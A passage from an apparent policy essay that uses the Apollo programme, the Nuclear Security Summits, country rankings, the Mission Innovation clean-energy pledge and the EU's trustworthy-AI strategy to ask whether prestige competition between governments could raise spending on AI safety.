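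NASA's review board reported in April that it could not identify the exact source of the fire, but it blamed six conditions, including the sealed oxygen atmosphere, the amount of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and the lack of a quick way out. The organisations in charge had not classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. The board did not list schedule pressure among the six conditions. But it found that the manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding and that another 623 followed after delivery, which suggests the programme was rushed.

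Later accounts put more weight on the schedule. In his memoir *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000), the flight director Gene Kranz recalls telling his team after the Apollo 1 fire that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day. But haste was probably only part of the cause, and an agency with no rival could have made the same mistake. NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed flights, and a Senate committee concluded in 1968 that this record of success had made the agency overconfident.

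The evidence of haste is stronger in the Soviet case. By April 1967, the Soviet Union had flown nobody since March 1965, while the United States had launched ten crewed Gemini missions in that time. The new Soyuz spacecraft had failed all three of its uncrewed tests, each in a different way. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes the political pressure on engineers to fly it anyway. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, and controllers ordered him home early. The main parachute did not come out of its container, the reserve parachute did not open properly, and Komarov died on impact.

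Both countries stopped to fix their spacecraft. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. It flew no astronauts for more than 20 months and still landed on the moon before the end of 1969, as Kennedy had promised. The race had therefore left more time for safety than people at the time probably believed. NASA was lucky that the Soviets also paused, for about 18 months after Soyuz 1. NASA soon took large risks again. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the moon on a Saturn V, a rocket that had never carried people and had malfunctioned badly on its previous flight. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence had warned that a Soviet crew might get around the moon first.

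A contest for prestige also gives governments a reason to hide accidents. In March 1961 a Soviet cosmonaut trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, suffered fatal burns in a pressure chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union kept the death secret for 25 years. Disclosure might not have changed NASA's plans, since American researchers had already experienced oxygen fires, but each side needed this kind of information from the other. AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet about their failures.

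### When the race is over

Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. Some of the decline that followed was normal, since designing and building a spacecraft costs more than flying it. The Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes also competed for money. But after the landing nobody had a strong reason to reverse the decline. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of its remaining moon landings, and in its 1973 budget proposal it explained that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished". By 2025 NASA received about 0.35 percent of federal spending, according to The Planetary Society.

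Musgrave and Nexon's *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* compares Apollo with the treasure fleets of Ming China five centuries earlier, treating both as ways to acquire symbols of political dominance. The Yongle emperor had seized the throne from his nephew, and he sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa to persuade foreign rulers to acknowledge him. His successors, who had inherited the throne legitimately, had less to prove and stopped after one more expedition.

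Neither stop did much harm, because a moon landing remains an achievement after the program ends. AI safety requires continuing work, since developers have to test each new model, monitor it for as long as people use it, and find new methods when the old ones stop working. A government could win a great deal of admiration for being the first to show that it can control a powerful AI agent, but it would win very little for controlling the next twenty, even though they might be more dangerous.

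NASA's history shows that safety can slip even after a race is over. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in response to the Apollo fire, and the panel outlasted the moon programme because it was established in law and did not depend on a rival. Even so, NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and investigators of both accidents found that schedule pressure had contributed. Ending a race would remove one source of pressure, but budgets and launch schedules can still create it.

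A state that wanted to use prestige to advance AI safety could use the excitement of a race to build laboratories and train researchers, then fund them by law. Or it could look for a contest that repeats every few years, such as a country ranking.

### What the four questions show

Nearly all of the US spending on the moon race was additional to what the government had already planned. Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, made no commitment to send people into space after Project Mercury, which aimed only to put a single astronaut into orbit. Four months later, Kennedy called for a moon landing. Few government programmes have such a clear earlier plan for comparison, or a recording of the president explaining why he changed it.

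**Could outsiders tell real achievement from relabelling?** Anyone with a television could watch the landing, and Soviet engineers had a strong motive to expose a fake. The Nixon administration also sent lunar samples to 135 countries. But outsiders could check only whether astronauts had reached the moon, and could not see the wiring inside the spacecraft or the list of unfinished engineering orders, where the danger was.

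The Soviet Union responded with its own moon program, but late and in secret. Its leaders committed to a crewed landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy, and gave the project less money than Apollo received. Its giant N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. Soviet officials denied until 1989 that they had been racing, which saved them some embarrassment. Kennedy had twice suggested that the two countries go to the moon together, to Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 and at the United Nations in 1963, but they never agreed to a joint mission.

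The arms race, the nearest equivalent to the AI capability race, continued during the moon race. Congress paid for Apollo mostly by adding to the budget, like the states in the two-prize example whose budgets could grow.

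## Nuclear security summits and country rankings

The moon race lost its urgency once one side had won. Summits and country rankings recur every year or two, so they might keep governments competing longer.

In April 2009 President Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not steal enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a crude bomb. The world had about 2,000 metric tons of these materials, some of it in poorly guarded research reactors. Obama and other leaders discussed the problem at four Nuclear Security Summits, in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Between 47 and 53 countries attended each one.

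### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a joint statement, which had to be vague enough for every country to accept. But the organisers also expected leaders to bring "house gifts", specific pledges by one country, such as sending its uranium abroad or passing a law. Later summits added "gift baskets", joint pledges by groups of countries. Governments reported on their progress at the next summit.

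*Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) explains why leaders made pledges at the nuclear security summits. Many wanted to be seen with Obama, who was very popular abroad in 2009, and they had to make a pledge on nuclear security to do so. The pledges were also fairly easy to make, because a country can guard its uranium better without losing ground to its rivals, as it might if it cut its arsenal or carbon emissions alone. Competing on AI safety would be harder wherever safety measures slow AI development.

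By the available counts, governments kept most of their pledges. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found that countries had fulfilled about 80 percent of more than 60 pledges from 2010 within two years. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that countries had carried out over three quarters of the 260 or more national pledges from the first three summits. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, count more than 935 commitments across all four summits, or about 18 per country. The totals differ because nobody had agreed on what counted as a pledge, and a training course could count for as much as the removal of enough uranium for several bombs.

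The physical results are more impressive. According to the White House, countries removed or diluted enough material for more than 150 nuclear weapons, from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, two years before Russia annexed Crimea. Tobey also lists security improvements at 32 buildings that stored weapons-usable material and radiation detectors at 328 border crossings. Countries moved about three tonnes of material to secure storage, which was less than 0.2 percent of the world's stock, but a bomb needs only tens of kilograms.

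### What would have happened anyway

Some pledges relabelled actions that countries had already taken. Chile's house gift in 2010 was to give up all 18 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium, which American officials had helped to remove before the summit opened. Britain got credit for a treaty against nuclear terrorism that it had ratified seven months earlier. Cann and colleagues counted both as fulfilled pledges. The approaching summit may have sped up Chile's removal, but the idea was older, since the United States had been paying to secure nuclear material abroad since the early 1990s.

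Tobey, who ran some of those programmes before the summits, writes that many removals and reactor conversions were already being prepared but lacked final approval. A summit gave officials a deadline. The White House similarly claims only that this progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the summits. There seems to be no controlled study of how much would have happened anyway.

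Treaty ratifications allow a rough comparison between countries that attended the summits and those that didn't. In 2005 governments agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which had covered only material in international transport, to include domestic storage and use. Cann and colleagues report that 19 countries ratified the amendment in the two years after the first summit, and that nearly half of them had attended. If that means nine of the 47 participants and ten of the roughly 145 other countries, participants ratified at nearly three times the rate of the rest. But the United States had invited many countries with nuclear industries, which had more reason to ratify anyway, so the summits' effect was probably smaller than this difference suggests.

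The evidence on spending is mixed. According to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, voluntary contributions to the nuclear security fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016. However, American programmes provided most of the world's money for this work, and Obama's last budget request proposed cutting them by 24 percent. As late as 2013, his administration had expected to request almost twice as much. It defended the cut by arguing that many projects were finished and that work in Russia had ended, but Tobey replies that useful work remained. Between 2009 and 2014, nine research reactors switched from bomb-grade uranium to safer fuel, down from 18 in the previous five years, although more reactors closed. The summits probably did more to speed up existing projects than to raise total spending.

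Outsiders could verify some pledges much more easily than others. American officials could weigh the uranium a country shipped to the United States, but nobody could tell whether a country had kept a promise to strengthen its "security culture". Governments rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, and no binding rule required inspections, although about 28 countries held or invited reviews by foreign experts. Most AI safety pledges would be more like promises about security culture than shipments of uranium, so they would be hard to verify, which is a problem for AI summits and the planned Manchester Compact. Pledges about budgets are also hard to check.

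### Russia stays away

Russia held more nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material than any other country, but it boycotted the 2016 summit. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the work of international bodies such as the IAEA, and that the summits had nothing left to discuss. Tobey thinks the quarrels over Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria also mattered, as did Obama's poor relationship with Putin. Obama's popularity had helped draw countries to the first summit, but by the last one Russia did not want to support a project so closely identified with him.

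A safety prize awarded by one rival is therefore unreliable. It motivates countries that want the host's approval, but can repel a country that wants to deny the host a success. If the United States started a safety contest and awarded the prizes itself, China might object for the same reason.

The summits also left out most of the world's countries. Organisers planned to invite about 25 and ended up inviting more than 50, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) concluded that the damage from excluding the rest may have outweighed the benefits of a smaller meeting. Excluded countries had less reason to adopt the summits' standards. Even so, the summits helped bring the treaty amendment into force in 2016, as the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026) points out.

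Countries continued to compete over nuclear weapons during the summits. Military programmes hold about 83 percent of weapons-usable material, and the summits concentrated on the civilian remainder. India and Pakistan sent delegations to all four summits and enlarged their arsenals in the same years. The United States and Russia reduced theirs, but under a separate treaty they signed a few days before the first summit.

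Attention to nuclear security faded quickly after the last summit in 2016. That summit adopted action plans for five international bodies, but the Belfer Center's *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* (2020) describes the plans as modest and largely an endorsement of existing work. Two years after the summit, Laura Holgate, who had led American preparations for the series, wrote that officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. In 2024, delegations at the IAEA's ministerial conference could not agree on a final statement, as Holgate recounts in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026). Holgate's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025) describes nuclear security as "in a phase of regression".

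The uranium removals have lasted much better than the diplomacy. Once uranium has left a country, it no longer needs guarding there, even if the next government rejects the pledge. Guards, training and inspections need funding every year, as does most AI safety work.

### Scoring nuclear security

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, began ranking countries on nuclear security in January 2012. The first edition covered 32 countries with weapons-usable material. Australia came first, the United States tied for 13th and North Korea came last, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). The United States would have come second if it had not had so many nuclear sites.

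The index now ranks the 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of such material on how well they protect it from theft. NTI ranks another 154 on their support for international efforts, and has a third ranking for protection against sabotage. Researchers from the Economist Group score each country out of 100 using laws, official reports, expert interviews and news coverage. Governments with nuclear material or facilities can comment on the draft results before publication.

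Public documents can show whether a country requires armed guards, but not whether the guards could stop an intruder. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists got through several barriers around the main American store of highly enriched uranium, exposing a weakness that reading American regulations would not have revealed.

There is little evidence that governments acted because of the index. In the 2020 edition, Pakistan gained seven points after adopting new regulations, the largest improvement among countries with weapons-usable material. But the threat from militants also gave Pakistan a reason to tighten security. In the 2023 edition, NTI attributed rising scores in the Global South partly to ten countries that had ratified the treaty amendment. The index would record such commitments whether or not it had prompted them.

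The years since 2016 are a better test of whether the ranking alone motivates governments, because NTI kept publishing its index after the summits stopped. NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* reported in 2020 that fewer countries were improving, and attributed this partly to the end of the summits. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the index began. The ranking alone was therefore not enough to sustain progress.

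### Why a bad rank hurts

Some rankings have had more influence. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that these rankings change what investors, voters and other governments think of a country, and that its leaders respond because they care about those opinions.

The World Bank's Doing Business report was an unusually successful country ranking. From 2006 it ranked countries on how quickly and cheaply a company could deal with regulations, such as those for starting a business. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) describes leaders who publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Narendra Modi wanted India to climb from about 130th to 30th.

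Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals to separate the effect of a country's rank from the effect of its actual regulations. Everyone read the same information about an unnamed emerging economy's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to recommend investing there.

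The group that saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher than the group that saw 130. Almost all of the difference came from the bad rank, which lowered ratings by 0.98 points compared with seeing no rank. The good rank raised them by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. Adjusting for the participants' backgrounds and strategies shrank the effect of the bad rank to 0.59 points, which was only weakly significant, but hardly changed the gap between the two ranks. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on actual investments, since real investors know much more than five facts about a country.

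If this pattern holds for AI safety, a ranking would do more to shame laggards than to reward leaders. That could help with protections that depend on the most careless developer, but shame works only on governments that need others' good opinion. North Korea, for example, has had little to lose from its place at the bottom of NTI's ranking.

The effect on regulation was smaller. Doshi and colleagues compared trends before and after the full ranking first appeared in 2006. Beyond the existing trend, the number of procedures needed to start a business fell by about 2 percent and the cost by about 5 percent, though both results were only weakly significant. The time and minimum capital required did not clearly depart from their earlier trends. The World Bank had already published much of the data before 2006, so this comparison may miss some of the effect.

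More than 50 governments set up committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Governments that wanted to reform anyway were presumably more likely to set up a committee. But countries with committees also gained about twice as many places per reform, which suggests they were choosing reforms that counted more toward the ranking, a practice Doshi and colleagues compare to teaching to the test.

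The test was not very good. It measured regulations on paper, and a study by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found that these had little to do with what companies experienced. In some countries with poor ranks for construction permits, builders got permits faster than in countries with better ranks.

### First in the world for pandemic preparedness

In October 2019 NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second with 77.9. On 26 February 2020, as COVID-19 spread, President Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing and said that the United States was rated number one.

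By the end of 2021, more than 800,000 Americans had died of the disease, the highest official death toll in the world and the highest rate in the G7. A president who wanted to sound reassuring could cite the index, though it did not cause those deaths.

Jennifer Nuzzo, Jessica Bell and Elizabeth Cameron, who helped create the index, replied in the medical journal JAMA in 2020 that it had measured America's resources and capabilities, which the country's leaders then failed to use well. The reply is partly fair, since the index also ranked the United States 175th for access to health care and found that no country was fully prepared. But most people see only the headline rank, and an index of preparedness leaves out something important if it can't predict whether a government will act on its preparations.

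Early studies found that the scores had not predicted how countries fared. A 2022 analysis in *The Lancet*, covering 177 countries, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of infection rates. In 2023, however, a study in *BMJ Global Health* by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including Nuzzo and Bell, corrected for two distortions. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, which the virus hit harder, and to record more of their deaths. After these corrections, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality. The index was therefore probably better than it looked in 2020, although its first-place ranking was still badly misleading.

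AI safety could have the same problem. A country may have a well-funded safety institute, good laws and excellent researchers, and still ignore them when a company wants to release a dangerous model.

### How the World Bank lost its ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking had a different problem, because the governments it ranked also owned the Bank. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the ranking against Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought deliberate manipulation was unlikely but did not consider the numbers credible. The Bank often changed its methods, so a country could move up or down the ranking without changing its laws.

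Two years later the Bank found irregularities in its data and suspended the report. It ended the ranking in September 2021, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Staff had altered data to lift China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition, at a time when the Bank's leaders were asking China and other members for more capital. The investigators said that senior leaders had pressured the staff. One of those leaders, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the findings. The investigators also described improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

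The scandal ruined the ranking, but it is also good evidence that rankings matter to powerful states. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's position, and would hardly have done so if they thought nobody read the ranking. A ranking that could make the Chinese or US government care about AI safety would also give that government a reason to pressure whoever compiled it.

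### Ranking countries on AI safety

At least one ranking already exists, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which covers 40 countries. According to a summary by ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published it. The index's six parts cover governance, institutions, regulation, research, international participation and preparation for existential risks.

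Its indicators mostly count documents, institutions and activity. A country earns points for laws and policy frameworks on AI safety, for publications and patents, and for the involvement of its government, companies and universities in international work. These are weak evidence of whether the country's AI systems are safe. For example, a government could raise its score by passing a law it never enforces.

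The index has already brought some prestige. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presented the result as a national achievement and credited the country with 8.3 percent of the world's published AI safety research. That share is surprisingly large for a country with no leading developer of frontier models, which suggests that safety research was defined broadly. Many universities will add the word "safety" to their papers if doing so earns them points.

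Broader indices have a similar weakness. The research centre behind the Global Index for AI Safety also helps to produce a wider index of AI governance, described in *AGILE Index 2025* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance (2024), ranked the Netherlands first in its first edition. By the second edition, Global South countries covered an average of 4.7 of its topics in national frameworks, up from 2.5. But the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 78 percent of the frameworks the index counted in those countries were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

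*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes indicators that come closer to measuring results, including evaluations of AI agents and findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Outsiders would learn more from these than from a list of laws, but like accident counts, they could penalise the country that looks hardest for problems.

Another of its indicators is more promising. It measures whether foreign developers use a country's safety tests and datasets, based on the documents those developers publish with their models. A government can't raise this figure by passing a law or renaming a budget. China would deserve its prestige if American companies tested their models with a Chinese benchmark because it caught problems that their own tests missed.

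## The pledge to double clean-energy research

On 30 November 2015, the leaders of 20 countries launched Mission Innovation at the UN climate conference in Paris. Each country pledged to try to double its public spending on clean-energy research within five years. This was a simpler contest than a ranking that combines dozens of indicators into one score. The founders included the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

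The pledge to double clean-energy research comes closer than any other international pledge to a spending contest over AI safety. Lower emissions, like safer AI, benefit the whole world whoever pays for the research. But a country that invents a better battery can also sell it, whereas few customers would pay for a better way to detect deception in an AI model. A pledge on AI safety would therefore probably be harder to keep.

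### How the pledge worked

In their launch statement, Mission Innovation members pledged to "seek to double" their clean-energy research spending and to publish information about it every year. Each government chose its own baseline year, decided which programmes counted as clean energy and reported its own figures, with no agreed audit.

The founding countries also made the pledge before they had published their baseline. *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy* (Leggett, 2015) described a plan to reach $20 billion, which implies a baseline of $10 billion. Six months later, Mission Innovation (2016) put the baseline at about $15 billion a year and the target at $30 billion by 2021. The European Union had just joined, but it added only about $1.2 billion to the baseline, so the founders were presumably counting more of their existing research. The higher baseline made the target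 harder to reach, so they weren't necessarily gaming it.

Members' baselines differed considerably, according to the data book that Mission Innovation (2019) compiled from their reports. Australia left out demonstration projects and Britain left out basic research. Japan used its 2016 fiscal year, which began four months after the launch. Sweden promised to double a budget of 134 million kronor for long-term research, which it could have done by moving into it less than a tenth of the roughly 1.5 billion kronor that its national energy research programme received in 2018.

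### Eight countries that said they had doubled

By 2020, 18 members had reported raising their clean-energy research spending from $8.1 billion to $13 billion over four years, or about 60 percent (Mission Innovation, 2021). Mission Innovation's account of its first five years gives a final increase of $5.8 billion a year, less than two fifths of the $15 billion planned in 2016. One reason is that the Trump administration withdrew the American pledge (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation [ITIF], 2018), which was to add $6.4 billion (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016).

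In June 2021, Mission Innovation (2021) listed eight countries that had doubled their spending. *Mission Innovation, Phase 2*, by ITIF's president, Atkinson (2023), found that Britain was the only member that had doubled its spending by 2020, based mostly on figures that governments report to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The table compares the growth the eight countries had reported to Mission Innovation by about 2018 with Atkinson's figures, which cover clean-energy research more broadly and adjust for inflation.

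| Country | Pledged spending, baseline to about 2018 | All public clean-energy research, 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | +155% | +113% |
| Netherlands | +105% | +54% |
| Chile | +89% | −52% |
| Finland | +69% | −41% |
| Japan | +68% | +15% |
| Norway | +64% | −1% |
| South Korea | +61% | +12% |
| Canada | +39% | +56% |

Both columns can be right, because Japan's baseline covered only part of its clean-energy research. The baseline was about $400 million, while Japan spent nearly $2.9 billion on clean-energy research in 2015. Doubling the baseline would add about $400 million, and Atkinson's figures show an increase of $437 million. Japan may therefore have kept its pledge while raising its total spending by only 15 percent.

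Finland is a worse case. If both sets of figures are accurate, it doubled its spending on the programmes covered by its pledge, from a baseline of about $65 million, while its total spending on clean-energy research fell by about two fifths, from $321 million to $189 million.

### How definitions produced growth

France started with a baseline of €440 million. From its first reporting year it also counted basic research, which the baseline had left out. By the third year it reported €471 million, an increase of 7 percent. But that total included €58.8 million of basic energy research that fitted no other category. Without it, French spending was €412 million, or 6 percent below the baseline. This calculation is rough because France did not divide its baseline into categories, but the change in definition probably made a fall in spending look like a rise.

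China reported by far the largest increase, from 25 billion to 42 billion yuan. Coal research accounted for 45 percent of it. This research is dual-use in a sense, because a more efficient power station emits less carbon per unit of electricity but also makes coal more attractive to burn. Excluding coal lowers China's growth only from 68 to 59 percent, so its other clean-energy research also grew quickly, at least on paper.

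In China's figures for the third year, however, all seven of the categories it used grew by 20 percent over the second year, allowing for rounding. Real research budgets rarely grow so uniformly, so somebody probably multiplied the previous year's figures by 1.2. This matters for the overall result because Mission Innovation attributes almost 40 percent of its members' increase to China.

Outsiders could therefore detect some relabelling, but only because governments had published their categories and explained some of their choices in notes. Outsiders could not check whether a project belonged in its category. Norway admitted in 2019 that it had overstated one part of its spending the year before, and nobody outside its government was responsible for catching such mistakes.

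### How much of the money was new

Mission Innovation (2019) described members as on track, with spending $4.6 billion a year above their baselines. ITIF (2019) found an increase of only $2.6 billion in the IEA's data for 2015 to 2018. The two figures cover different programmes, so the $2 billion gap does not measure relabelling. Germany, for example, launched three programmes after the pledge that it reported to Mission Innovation but not to the IEA. Still, a government can raise its pledged spending without raising its total by moving money from one kind of clean-energy research to another, so the broader figures are a better guide to additional spending.

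Atkinson's headline finding is that public investment rose by only 16 percent from 2015 to 2020. That figure is the unweighted average of the countries' percentage changes, so Chile's cut of $7 million affects it more than the United States' increase of $2.4 billion. Total spending rose by 27 percent, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion, excluding China and India, for which Atkinson had no data. Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposed cuts, so the United States provided over two fifths of that increase even after abandoning its pledge. Spending in the other countries rose by 23 percent.

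Some of that 23 percent would have happened anyway. The Netherlands said it had met its target with money from a budget of €300 million a year for a national climate agreement. Five days before the Paris launch, the British government announced that it would double its energy innovation programme to £500 million over five years, although officials may already have had the pledge in mind. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from Canada. Its 2017 budget cited the commitment to double a baseline of C$387 million and proposed new spending to help meet it.

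The pledge probably raised spending somewhat, but by much less than the promised doubling. In the countries with data outside the United States, its average effect was below 23 percent, unless budgets would have fallen without it.

### Cooperation, rivalry and stimulus

Governments have traditionally spent more on energy research when oil was expensive. But spending on clean energy kept growing after oil prices fell, as Laura Diaz Anadon pointed out in a Belfer Center press release. *Energy Innovation Funding and Institutions in Major Economies* (Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues, including Anadon, *Nature Energy*, 2022) considers three other possible explanations: economic crisis, cooperation through Mission Innovation, and competition with China. It uses data on public energy research in the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Britain from 2000 to 2018 to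 test statistically whether changes in funding were associated with each of the three.

Cooperation through Mission Innovation was associated with a jump in clean-energy research funding, and competition with China with gradual growth. Stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis raised research budgets only for fossil fuels and nuclear power. This is surprising because the American stimulus law of 2009 put $90 billion into clean energy, according to Cipher News' *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation*. Governments trying to create jobs quickly may prefer to fund established industries rather than research.

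The University of Cambridge, where one of the researchers works, announced that competition "led to" significant increases in clean-energy investment, but the study's abstract reports only associations. All eight economies were founding members of Mission Innovation, so the study had no non-members to compare them with. The data also end three years after the launch. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement less than two weeks after the launch, so a jump in funding at that time could have come from the pledge, the agreement, or the concern about climate change that produced both.

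Members' reported spending rose from 13 percent above their baselines in the first year to 55 percent in the third despite the American withdrawal, so rivals were not simply matching one another's pledges. The competition with China was over industries such as solar panels and batteries, where research could win sales. AI developers also compete for sales, but mostly by making their systems more capable. Rivalry with China is therefore more likely to raise spending on AI capability than on safety, except where safety helps sell the product.

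In the energy case, fossil fuels are the nearest equivalent to the capability race. Meckling and colleagues found that fossil fuels' share of public energy research funding stayed stable from 2000 to 2018, while newer kinds of clean energy gained share at the expense of nuclear power. Total funding grew, so governments were spending more on fossil-fuel research in 2018 than in 2000.

### What an AI safety pledge would need

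Suppose a government spends $200 million a year on AI safety, including $20 million on alignment research. If it chooses alignment research as its baseline, it can double that figure by moving $20 million from testing, without increasing its total safety spending. To prevent this, a pledge would need a common definition that covers all safety spending. Governments would also have to report dual-use spending, such as research on reliability, on a separate line. Otherwise reliability research could inflate their safety figures, as coal inflated China's clean-energy figures. Britain would have to divide up even its funding for the AI Security Institute in this way.

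Members would also need to fix their baselines in advance. They could use the last complete budget year before negotiations began and publish a list of the programmes included. If a country later widened its definition of qualifying research, it would have to recalculate its baseline to match. Under this rule, France could still have counted fundamental research, but it would have had to add such research to its original €440 million too.

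Third, outside auditors would need to read a sample of grants and contracts as well as budgets. Honest governments would benefit most from this, as in the two-prize example. ITIF could compare members' own claims with the IEA's statistics, but there are no comparable international figures for AI safety. Some of the spending would also be secret, particularly in military and intelligence agencies, so a pledge might have to leave it out.

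Doubling is a poor target for a field that starts with very little money. Indonesia promised to multiply its clean-energy research spending by nine, from a baseline of about $17 million. Britain more than doubled its spending and still ranked only 13th of 20 in Atkinson's table of spending as a share of GDP. Most governments spend so little on AI safety that they could double that amount with a few grants. A target based on the size of the economy, or on total government spending on AI, would require more money from the countries that can afford it.

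Members lost nothing by missing Mission Innovation's target. When they began a second phase in June 2021, they dropped the promise to double research spending and organised the work around joint projects on power systems, shipping and hydrogen. Atkinson wants to expel countries that refuse to report accurate data or to raise their spending at least twice as fast as GDP grows until it reaches 0.1 percent of GDP. The threat of expulsion might work on a small country that values its membership. In an AI safety pledge, expulsion would be risky because it could remove the United States or China, the two countries whose spending matters most.

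## Europe's bet that trustworthy AI would sell

The European Union hoped it could sell safe AI. It needed an advantage because it was already far behind on capability. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4 to €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, wanted public and private investment to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It also argued that Europe's values gave it a "competitive edge", because people and companies need to trust a technology in the long run.

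A year later, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the plan in commercial terms. European companies already had a reputation for safe, well-made products, and the Commission wanted to add a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI", betting that the market would reward safety.

### Metzinger and the red lines

The Commission asked 52 experts to work out what trustworthy AI meant. In April 2019 they published voluntary guidelines that defined it as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy and transparency. A checklist, also voluntary, turned these requirements into questions for developers.

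One of the 52, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the week they appeared. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he said the guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and described the talk of ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger defined ethics washing as companies cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had already discussed "ethics washing" in 2018.

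The drafting gave Metzinger some evidence. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to list things Europe should never do with AI. They proposed bans on research into autonomous weapons, on scoring citizens, on automatically identifying people by their faces, and on AI systems that hide what they are. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats, and many of their representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines". The final text called such uses "concerns". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on draft passages, expresses the same disappointment.

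Smuha, who coordinated the group, replied in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and that expert groups cannot make law. Any member could have written a dissent, but all of them, including Metzinger, signed. In June 2019 the same group advised the EU to consider binding rules for AI that could greatly affect people's lives. Industry did not cause every deletion from the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI becoming too intelligent to control, was removed after two academics threatened to resign over it.

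Later events mostly support Smuha. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The Act exempts military systems. If companies hoped that voluntary ethics would prevent legislation, they failed. But Metzinger was right that the Commission wanted to develop a market, as the Commission itself had said. Metzinger did not object to that aim, and in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, called the basic European idea exactly right and hoped that trustworthy technology could be a unique selling point for a continent that had already lost parts of the race.

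### The California and Brussels effects

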